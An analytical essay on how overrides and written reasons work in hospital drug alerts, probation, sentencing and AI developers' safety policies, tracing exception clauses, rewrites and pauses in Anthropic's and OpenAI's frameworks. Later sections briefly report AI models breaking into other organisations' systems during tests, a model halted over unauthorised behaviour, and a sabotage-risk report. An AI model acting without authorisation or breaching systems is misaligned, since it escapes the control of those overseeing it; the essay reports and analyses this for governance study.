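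The alert concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. Half of the trial used the hospitals' standard practice. In the other half, clinicians got a nearly "hard stop" alert, which they could not simply click past, and they usually had to phone the pharmacy to get the drug.

Clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 128 of 148 alerts (86 percent) in the control group and 83 of 194 (43 percent) in the group with the near-hard stop. But according to Penn Medicine, the university's review board ended the trial after six months because the near-hard stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. None of them came to harm.

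At the control group's rate, clinicians would have overridden about 168 of the 194 alerts, so the near-hard stop prevented about 85 overrides. If these included the four patients whose treatment was delayed, at least about 1 in 21 of the prevented overrides would have been right. If the other 81 would all have been mistakes, the near-hard stop did more good than harm unless delaying a needed treatment is more than 20 times as bad as giving a dangerous combination. However, the main results show only what clinicians ordered, not which orders were mistakes, and some delays may never have been noticed.

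The researchers also measured success in a way that hid the problem. They counted any case where the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes as the desired response, so a patient who went without an urgently needed drug could have counted as a success.

A telephone call takes about as long for a good override as for a bad one. A written reason takes less time and is easier to give when the override is sound, so it should block fewer good overrides. None of these trials tested this by comparing the two methods.

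### When having to explain oneself improves thinking

Psychologists have studied more generally how people's judgment changes when they expect to explain themselves, a condition they call accountability. Hall (2015) cites the best-known review, by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), for the finding that accountability can either reduce or amplify cognitive biases. Hall also lists studies that link accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance reviews and more age stereotyping. In a later chapter, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) propose a framework for predicting whether accountability will reduce bias, worsen it or have no effect.

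Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People think more self-critically only when they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. The table lists these conditions and a related finding about whether the audience judges the process or the outcome.

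| Condition | Favours careful thought | Favours conformity or self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| When people learn that they must explain | Before they decide | After they have committed themselves |
| What they know about the audience | They do not know its views | They know which answer it wants |
| What the audience judges | How they reached the decision | Only how it turned out |

One reason for this pattern is that people generally want the approval of those they answer to, which Psych Safety's *Accountability* identifies as a central assumption of Tetlock's theory. The easiest way to win approval is to say what the audience wants to hear, but people who don't know what that is have to prepare for objections from several sides. People who have already acted may lose respect if they admit a mistake, so they look for arguments in favour of what they did.

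The preference for judging the process has a similar basis. People who answer only for results may become too anxious to think well, or may keep putting money into a failing project because stopping would mean admitting failure. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging the process, but notes their blind spots. Later work suggests the best form of accountability depends on the task. One obvious risk of judging only the process is that staff learn to keep tidy records without making better decisions.

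The antibiotic prompt met these conditions only in part. It appeared after the clinician had chosen the drug but before the order was final, so she could still change her mind, and after the first few prompts she would know to expect them. But the prompt displayed the guideline, so the answer the audience wanted was obvious. In the pilot, Persell and colleagues expected the prospect of being seen by peers to move clinicians towards the guideline. Based on accountability research, we would expect these conditions to produce conformity more than careful thought. Conformity is enough when the guideline is nearly always right, but if the rule were often wrong, the same prompt would also discourage people from correcting it.

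To get more careful thought, an institution would have to design the requirement differently. It could tell staff, before they see a case, that their reasons will be read by a reviewer whose preference they don't know. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff followed the rule, because if they have to explain only overrides, they can infer which decision the institution prefers.

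## What do the written reasons say, and does anyone check them?

A written reason can be useful after the decision too, provided it is true and someone reads it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists four purposes for recording why a clinician overrode an alert. Having to justify the override may deter it. The pharmacist, or whoever else handles the order next, can learn from the reason that the prescriber knew about the danger. The record can protect the prescriber if the patient comes to harm and sues. It can also help the people who maintain the alerts to fix them.

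Each purpose needs a different kind of reason. A doctor who wants protection has to show that she saw the warning, so "aware of interaction" may be enough. A pharmacist needs to know what the doctor plans to do about the danger, and someone repairing the rule needs to know what the rule got wrong.

### Reasons chosen from a menu

Wright and colleagues collected a year's drug-interaction alerts from ten American healthcare organisations. Clinicians overrode 2.8 million of the 3.1 million alerts, or 91 percent, and chose a reason from a menu for 2 million of those overrides. The menus had between 3 and 100 options, and the ten sites together offered 177 different reasons. The researchers sorted these into 12 categories, three of which accounted for 78 percent of the reasons chosen.

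| Category | Example from a menu | Share of reasons chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | "Will monitor" | 40% |
| Not clinically significant | "Inaccurate warning" | 20% |
| Benefit outweighs risk | "No good alternative" | 18% |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | "Patient tolerated before" | 6% |
| Dose adjusted | "Adjusted dose" | 5% |
| Nothing to do with drug interactions | "Patient is NOT pregnant" | 4% |
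| Someone else's responsibility | "Defer to pharmacist" | 3% |

Half of the 177 reasons were irrelevant to drug interactions, mostly because hospitals used one menu for every type of alert. Clinicians still chose these reasons about 85,000 times, so some of them evidently weren't reading what they selected. Wright and colleagues suspect that many pick the first item or a random one to get past the screen.

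The menus also worked badly for pharmacists. When a clinician chose "defer to pharmacist", the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) report in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that even when pharmacists do see the reasons, they often find them ambiguous.

Compulsory menus also showed no sign of deterring overrides. Clinicians overrode 93 percent of alerts at the two sites that required a reason for every override. At the other eight, they overrode 90 percent and gave a reason for 37 percent of those overrides. The sites had different alerts and patients, so compulsory menus may still have had a small deterrent effect. Choosing from a menu takes much less thought than typing a justification that colleagues will see, as doctors did in the antibiotic trial.

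Wright and colleagues did not measure whether the reasons were useful for any of the four purposes. A stock phrase can be true, and many interaction alerts are unimportant. To check whether a reason is true, someone has to compare it with the patient's record.

### Checking the reasons against the record

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked the reasons given for overrides by the 62 primary-care clinicians with the highest override rates. The clinicians had to choose a reason before they could continue. Reviewers looked in the patients' charts for evidence that the reason was true or that the clinician had done what it promised. For the first two reasons in the table, they checked only overrides they had already judged appropriate.

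| Reason given | What the reviewers looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A changed dose, or suitable monitoring | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug to tell | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | A possible reason elsewhere in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

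Claims about the past turned out to be true much more often than promises about the future were kept. This is partly because the software only recorded the promise, so a doctor who chose "will monitor" still had to remember to order the test. The reviewers also set deadlines, such as three weeks for a clotting test, so a test ordered late counted as missing.

The reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68 percent) appropriate, but clinicians did what they had promised in only 214 of those cases. If an override counts as sound only when the clinician also kept the promise, 43 percent of the 496 were sound.

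*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* also found that promises were common when it examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 89 percent of the 742 overrides, the clinician promised to do something later, such as repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These clinicians were postponing the decision more than disagreeing with the alert.

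The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, in which a clinician has a good reason but doesn't write it down. In a more extreme example, clinicians at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, overrode 4.2 million medication alerts from June 2015 to December 2017. They selected no reason for 38 percent of them and "physician approved override", which explains nothing, for another 43 percent. They typed a comment for fewer than one override in 200, and about two-thirds of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

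But when two researchers compared 307 of the overrides with the patients' records, they judged 79.5 percent appropriate. The sample contained far fewer duplicate-drug alerts than the hospitals actually produced, so the true figure may differ. Still, a reviewer who saw only the written reasons would have badly underestimated these clinicians. Written reasons, including fluent promises to monitor the patient, are weak evidence of whether an override was appropriate.

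### Angry comments that exposed broken alerts

The best evidence that written reasons are useful comes from hospitals that use them to fix the rules. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher noticed that some clinicians sounded furious in the comments they wrote when overriding alerts. The comments were on file for audits, but nobody was using them to check the alerts.

Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then examined the comments systematically. Of the 282 alert rules that had fired in just under two years, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of these and checked the complaints against patients' records and the rule's logic. Sixty-two rules were broken, meaning that they had fired at least once when, by their own logic, they should not have. Another 13 did not account for an important fact in the patient's chart.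 More than a quarter of the 282 rules were therefore faulty, and the true share may be higher because the researchers did not check rules with fewer than ten comments.

One alert warned that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Clinicians complained that the patient did have a recent, normal result. The rule misfired when the potassium field contained a word, such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled blood sample), instead of a number. After the hospital fixed it, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. One doctor commented "you are stupid" on another rule, which told doctors to prescribe a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one because it did not recognise carvedilol as a beta blocker.

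Ranking rules by how often clinicians commented was no better than guessing at identifying the faulty ones (AUC 0.49). Ranking them by the share of comments that contained irritated words or punctuation did better (AUC 0.72), and 16 of the top 20 rules were faulty, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. Partners now emails all the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

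Elsewhere, there can be too many comments for staff to read. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 override comments in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had two physicians and the language model GPT-4 separately summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five specialists, who did not know who wrote each summary, rated GPT-4's summaries about as useful as the physicians' and more complete. The study did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts.

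These comments were useful even though many were rude, brief and unsuitable as justifications. Clinicians wrote them because the alerts were wrong, not because they had to defend a decision. If a hospital punished careless comments, it might get politer ones but learn less from them.

### What federal probation officers write

Federal probation has much stricter rules. Cohen and colleagues explain that, under judicial policy, overrides should be relatively rare. An officer who makes a discretionary override must write a comprehensive justification, and a supervisor must review and approve every override, including those that follow the policy on sex offences.

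The researchers classified the reasons for 11,502 discretionary overrides. The most common was a drug or alcohol problem, which officers cited in 25 percent of cases. Mental health came next at 14 percent, followed by failure to comply with supervision and a violent history or tendency, at 12 percent each. Officers could give more than one reason.

More than half of the reasons concerned facts that the risk score already includes, such as drug problems, criminal record and employment. These officers counted these facts twice, as some New York judges seem to do. Cohen and colleagues think officers may believe the score gives these facts too little weight. An officer might reasonably say that a yes-or-no item about drug use doesn't distinguish an occasional user from someone with a severe addiction. But discretionary overrides made the risk levels less accurate overall, so the extra weight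 does not seem to have helped.

Some officers gave reasons that had little to do with risk. They mentioned location monitoring in about 9 percent of the overrides. Monitoring makes a case more work to supervise, and raising the person's risk level was a way to get more supervision time. The courts could use these reasons to improve their system, for example by recording workload separately from risk.

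Supervisors' approval evidently did not stop officers from counting facts twice. It may have stopped worse overrides, but the study could not show this because it includes only overrides that took effect. Researchers would also need the refused requests to measure the value of approval, or a comparison with districts where officers could override without it.

### Judges' statements of reasons

Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a range of months in prison based mainly on the offence and the defendant's criminal record. A judge who goes above the range makes a protective override, and one who goes below it makes a permissive override. Under 18 U.S.C. 3553(c), the judge must explain any sentence outside the range. According to *United States v. Jeffrey Jackson*, an appeals court decision, the judge must write the reasons "with specificity" on a standard form, and the court must report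 every sentence within 30 days to the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines.

Courts nearly always send their sentencing documents to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. In a 2003 report to Congress, the Commission said that compliance was generally high and that it had received documents for about 60,000 cases in one year. *Federal Drug Offenses*, a report by Congress's audit office on sentences from 1999 to 2001, found that the Commission received at least 96 percent of the key documents in drug cases. A small share of cases had information that was missing, incomplete or too hard to interpret.

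Even so, the forms could not show whether the judges' departures were justified. The auditors found that some courts were more likely than others to go below the guidelines, even after they adjusted for differences between offenders and offences. They could not tell whether the differences between courts were unwarranted, because the data did not allow a full comparison of the cases. The Commission relied on the form alone for information about departures, so it could not learn anything a judge left out.

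According to Clausen (2011), most appeals courts let a sentence stand even if the judge gave no written reasons. One court upheld a sentence outside the range although the judge had not shown, on paper or at the hearing, that he had considered the factors the law required. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a stricter view and vacated a sentence. Defendants may have little to gain from an appeal if the likely result is the same sentence with better documentation, and Clausen cites one who declined to insist on a correction.

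In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *History and Purpose of Statement of Reasons Form*, the Court also struck down 18 U.S.C. 3742(e), which had governed how appeals courts reviewed sentences. Because both changes happened at once, comparing judges' reasons before and after 2005 would not isolate the effect of appellate review.

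The form itself may also influence judges. In 2016, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New York, upheld a 46-month sentence but asked for the form to be changed. In its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the court objected to a tick-box that let judges stay within the range simply because they saw no reason to leave it, which the court thought conflicted with the law. Such a box makes it easier to follow the rule than to think about it, and asking for reasons only when people override carries the same risk.

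Judges must complete most sections of the current U.S. Courts form, *Statement of Reasons* (2025), for every felony sentence. The form is marked "Not for Public Disclosure", so outsiders cannot check the written reasons, although judges must also explain their sentences in open court.

Kentucky's bail law asks for much less: as Albright noted, a few words to the pretrial officer are enough.

### Who reads the reasons, and what happens next

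Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation applies to banks that use their own models to rate borrowers. When staff override a rating, the bank must document the override and track how the loan performs. The other institutions mostly have no such duty.

| Regime | Who writes, and when | Who reads | What follows from a bad reason | Are outcomes tracked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts at most hospitals | Prescriber, while ordering | Often nobody | Usually nothing | Only in research |
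| Alerts at Partners HealthCare | Clinician, when overriding | Maintenance team, daily | The team may still learn that the alert is faulty | Faults in alerts, not harm to patients |
| Federal probation | Officer, before approval | Supervisor | Supervisor can refuse the override | In studies by the courts' own researchers |
| Federal sentencing | Judge, at judgment | Sentencing Commission, and appeals courts if someone appeals | The sentence usually stands | Not on the form |
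| EU bank ratings | Bank staff, when overriding | The bank and its supervisors | Depends on the bank and its supervisors | Yes, by law |

The evidence is strongest for sending reasons to someone who can repair the rule. Partners found dozens of faults this way, and in the digoxin case the repair halved the number of alerts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission could use judges' reasons similarly. In *Booker*, quoted in a 2012 Commission report, the Supreme Court expected the Commission to "modify its Guidelines in light of what it learns". But someone who repairs the rule improves future recommendations and may do nothing about a bad override today.

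Wright and colleagues recommend letting clinicians order the promised test from the alert itself, so that choosing "will monitor" starts the monitoring. This seems likely to work because clinicians forget many of these promises, but only one of their ten sites had tried it, and only for a few interactions. They also recommend short menus specific to each alert. Shorter menus should produce fewer absurd answers, though clinicians could still choose the first item without reading it.

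The argument for having a supervisor approve overrides, or an appeals court review them, rests mainly on common sense. Either can reject a bad reason, but federal supervisors approved thousands of overrides whose written reasons repeated what the score already covered, and appeals courts usually tolerated missing reasons. A reviewer who sees only a plausible explanation also can't tell whether the person who wrote it is usually right.

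Tracking outcomes could show that, even for people who write badly. It has not been proven to improve overrides, and it can't be done for refused loans because of the selective labels problem. It is most useful when combined with the reasons, as in the Chinese lender's data on officers' notes about family support.

The federal probation system could also compare outcomes by reason. About 2,900 of the discretionary overrides cited drug or alcohol problems. If researchers matched the people in those cases with others who had the same score and no override, the groups would be large enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points in rearrest rates. Closer supervision might hide some of the difference, as in the earlier comparisons. But if people overridden for one kind of reason were rearrested much more often than their scores predicted, and people overridden for another were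 not, supervisors would know which reasons to accept.

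## What exceptions do AI developers' safety policies allow, and how have they been used?

A safety policy names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each one, and lists the safeguards a developer must have once a model reaches it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reaches this threshold needs the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Before going ahead,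 they share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body the company consults.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic must by default treat a model as having reached a threshold unless tests show that it is far enough below. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company must either use temporary measures that protect equally well or withdraw the model.

A bail score is calculated by adding up points, but AI developers have no formula for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold in their safety policies. The people who could make an exception to a policy also judge whether it applies, so they can often get the result they want without making an exception. The European loan officers who could not override a rejection had a similar power, because they entered the data used to calculate the score.

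### Four kinds of departure

A developer can end up doing something its policy seemed to rule out in four ways.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Is it an override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | The developer departs from what the text requires | Testing a model after the deadline | Yes |
| Exception clause | The text itself lets the developer depart from its usual requirements | Lowering safeguards because a rival has none | Yes |
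| Rewrite | The developer changes the text for all later decisions | Extending the deadline | Not plainly |
| Open discretion | The text leaves a question to someone's judgment | Deciding that an argument for safety is strong enough | Not plainly |

Rewriting a safety policy is like a bank moving its cut-off score. The bank has not overridden the score for any applicant, but it may now accept people it would have refused the day before. One sign that a rewrite works like an override is that the developer soon does something the old text would have forbidden.

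Open discretion in a safety policy is like the band of scores within which some banks let staff use their own judgment. A bank could lower its override rate by widening that band, and a developer could likewise have no exceptions if it made its policy vague enough.

### What the clauses allow

The main exception clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April 2026.

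| Policy | What the clause allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | Limiting the further training of a model that is just below a threshold | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Lowering safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
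| Anthropic 3.1 | Going ahead mainly because rivals' systems already create much of the risk | Board and trust, which must both approve |
| Anthropic 3.1 | Pausing when the policy does not require it | Not specified |

Both versions of Anthropic's policy also let the Responsible Scaling Officer make judgment calls about what the policy means and how it applies. This is open discretion, though a generous enough interpretation can have the same effect as an exception. In version 2.2, Anthropic added that it would aim to clarify any unintended ambiguity in the next update, but version 3.1 omits that statement.

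OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for adjusting its requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

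The argument for such clauses follows from the cost formula, in which C2 is the harm a restriction would prevent. Suppose that misuse of a model released without a safeguard would cause 100 units of harm, and that a needless delay would cause 5. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above 5/(5 + 100), or about 5 percent. But if the same person could do 90 units of that harm anyway with a rival's unprotected model, delay prevents only 10 units, and the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 10), or about 33 percent.

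This calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If two developers both reason this way, each can lower its safeguards because the other has done so. OpenAI's last condition limits how far this can go, because its safeguards can't fall below those of the rival it is responding to. Anthropic's clause in version 2.2 had no such limit, but it did require the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

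The other weakness is that the developer judges for itself how much risk its rivals create, and it gains from concluding that they create a lot. When researchers paid Indian loan officers for every approval, the officers rated the same kinds of loans as safer. A developer under commercial pressure could likewise underestimate a model's risk without being dishonest.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. If leadership rejects a recommendation, it overrides the group's advice but still follows the framework.

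Fortune (2025) described the April 2025 change as a large loosening. It reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's own summary of the clause mentions only a rival's "high-risk" system. The original framework of December 2023 applied the "medium risk" limit to the risk left after safeguards. A highly capable model with strong enough safeguards could therefore qualify for release under both versions, so the change to this limit was smaller than Fortune's account suggests.

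The update removed one subject, persuasion, from the framework entirely. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning with its products. A decision to release a highly persuasive model, however risky, can therefore no longer count as an exception to the framework.

These clauses may change again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting that framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds set largely in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version could tighten, loosen or drop the clause on rivals, which was written when models were still far from those thresholds.

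### Small breaches, followed by looser rules

The clearest breaches are those Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under a safety policy. In October 2024, the company identified four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had let its staff get better results from the models and so improved the tests.
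- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy with others that it considered stronger. The old text was ambiguous about whether this required a policy update.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without them, a test can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.
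- In one subject, it had not designed its tests to show the required safety margin, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four problems had posed minimal risk, and nothing suggests otherwise. It responded to one by starting to track gaps in its testing techniques, which made the existing rule more effective. It dealt with the other three by changing the policy's text. The new version extended the deadline to six months, removed the ambiguity about test tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with an informal estimate of how further scaling would affect the results.

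Anthropic missed a three-month testing deadline by three days, or about 3 percent, and then doubled the time allowed. It said the three-month cycle had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, which may be right. The Boston hospital that read its doctors' override comments also repaired many faulty alerts, and it was right to do so. But there, the staff who maintained the alerts checked the doctors' complaints against patients' records, whereas Anthropic both missed the deadline and decided that the deadline was the problem.

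A rewrite in May 2025 had larger stakes. The ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, employees working for a capable foreign government). Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process the weights. On its updates page, Anthropic describes this as a minor revision that amends a footnote. Eight days after the change took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard.

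Anthropic explained that the weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which it thought was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief could put the weights online, where large numbers of people could use them. The timing suggests that the old standard might have been hard to meet by the release date, though Anthropic may have thought its security met that standard too.

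Rewrites have also made policies stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for models that could help a moderately funded state programme to develop weapons.

### From version 2.2 to version 3.0

The largest rewrite came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

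| Situation | Version 2.2 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Security for a dangerous model is not ready | Use equally protective temporary measures or delete the weights, and stop training models at least as capable | Explain the risks and the decision in public; delay is compulsory only in certain competitive situations |
| A model could help expert teams to develop new weapons | Anthropic expects to need ASL-4 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
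| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by states | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development and regular tests |

For the industry as a whole, Anthropic now recommends roughly the security level that version 2.2 required for the fastest research models. The recommendation appears in a column next to Anthropic's own plans.

The company cites a collective action problem as its reason. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

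Under version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic must still delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and that its own safeguards fall short of theirs. If a competitor invents a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

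These duties do not cover the case in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, a pledge to pause would hurt Anthropic the most and, by its own argument, achieve the least. Under version 2.2, uncertainty about a model's abilities triggered the safeguards, whereas under version 3.1, uncertainty about competitors means that no delay is required. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Allegheny County's hotline showed how much changing the default can shift staff decisions, even when staff remain free to decide either way.

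Critics could also point to the timing of this rewrite. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models able to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold. But it said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic used open discretion in both directions, giving itself the benefit of the doubt on the threshold and then taking an extra precaution. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with others that describe the danger differently.

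In the company's defence, the old pledge was never unconditional, since version 2.2 already allowed the board to lower safeguards because of rivals. Version 3.0 mostly took this exception out of a footnote and made it central to the policy. One check became stronger, because the trust must now approve a decision that relies heavily on competitors' risk, whereas before the board only had to consult it. The check is weak, however, in that it applies only when such reasoning plays "a major role". Internal experts draft the risk report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer review and approve it, and the officer also interprets the policy, so both can influence whether the trust's approval is required.

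The policy had reached version 3.3 by the end of May 2026. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating risk assessments between reports. Anthropic mentions no change to the officer's judgment calls, the approval rule or the freedom to pause in its notes on these versions.

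### Caution that the text did not require

Developers have also been more careful than their policies required. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. In February 2026, it applied its safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI stated in the system cards, the safety documents published with each release, that it had no definitive evidence that either one had reached the threshold and was acting as a precaution.

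These ratings are protective uses of discretion. If Anthropic had faced the same doubt in 2025, version 2.2 would have required it to apply the stronger safeguards, and doing so would not have counted as an exception. So whether a cautious decision goes beyond the rule depends on how the rule treats doubt as well as on how careful the developer is.

In 2026, several developers' models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and stronger protective decisions followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model until the work met stricter security controls. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and its framework requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so the pause was partly ordinary compliance.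 OpenAI went further by pausing some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold.

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The framework's binding thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but not a model's tendency to act without permission. Judging by the published reason, the halt looks like a protective exception. But the model's cyber abilities may have required stronger safeguards anyway, in which case OpenAI was following its rule.

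On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out a series of delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his reason as "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety."

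Anthropic's published policy does not appear to have required the pause, and version 3.1 had made explicit that the company could pause anyway. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, so the pause seems to have had practical effects. It is also some evidence that a developer can stop without a binding pledge even when delay is expensive, as it was for Anthropic less than two weeks after it sold shares to the public.

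Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the measures as experiments and considers self-regulation insufficient. He wants the law to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to what Anthropic had promised to do alone under version 2.2 of its policy, and it fits the company's argument that such a rule works only if it binds everyone.

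Outsiders also can't be sure why a company holds back. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. For instance, a developer short of computing power might delay a model it could not have served to customers anyway and call the delay caution.

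### Why the known cases give no override rate

The table lists these cases with the reason that the developer published.

| Date | Rule | Decision | Kind and direction | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: test every three months | Finished three days late | Permissive breach | Better tests |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: use the named test tasks | Used other tasks | Possible permissive breach | Stronger tests; the text was ambiguous |
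| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: test models' full abilities | Left out basic techniques | Permissive breach | None, but risk judged low |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: show a sixfold margin | Did not design one set of tests to show it | Permissive breach | No reliable way to predict the margin |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: test every three months | Extended to six months | Permissive rewrite | Short deadlines led to rushed tests |
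| Apr 2025 | OpenAI: assess persuasion | Removed it from the framework | Permissive rewrite | Other company rules would cover it |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: protect weights from insiders | Excluded more insiders | Permissive rewrite | Theft by a few employees adds little risk |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI: safeguards for High biology | Applied them without proof of High | Protective discretion | Precaution |
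| Feb 2026 | OpenAI: safeguards for High cybersecurity | Applied them without proof of High | Protective discretion | Precaution |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: junior-researcher threshold | Judged it not reached, but reported on sabotage risk | Discretion in both directions | The judgment had become subjective |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: pause without required safeguards | Dropped the general pledge | Permissive rewrite | A lone pause could make the world less safe |
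| Aug 2026 | OpenAI: safeguards for Critical models | Paused work on Astra | Protective discretion, partly compliance | Might have reached Critical |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI: release with sufficient safeguards | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Protective, perhaps compliance | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic: free to pause | Paused general releases and delayed training | Protective use of a clause | A higher standard of safety |

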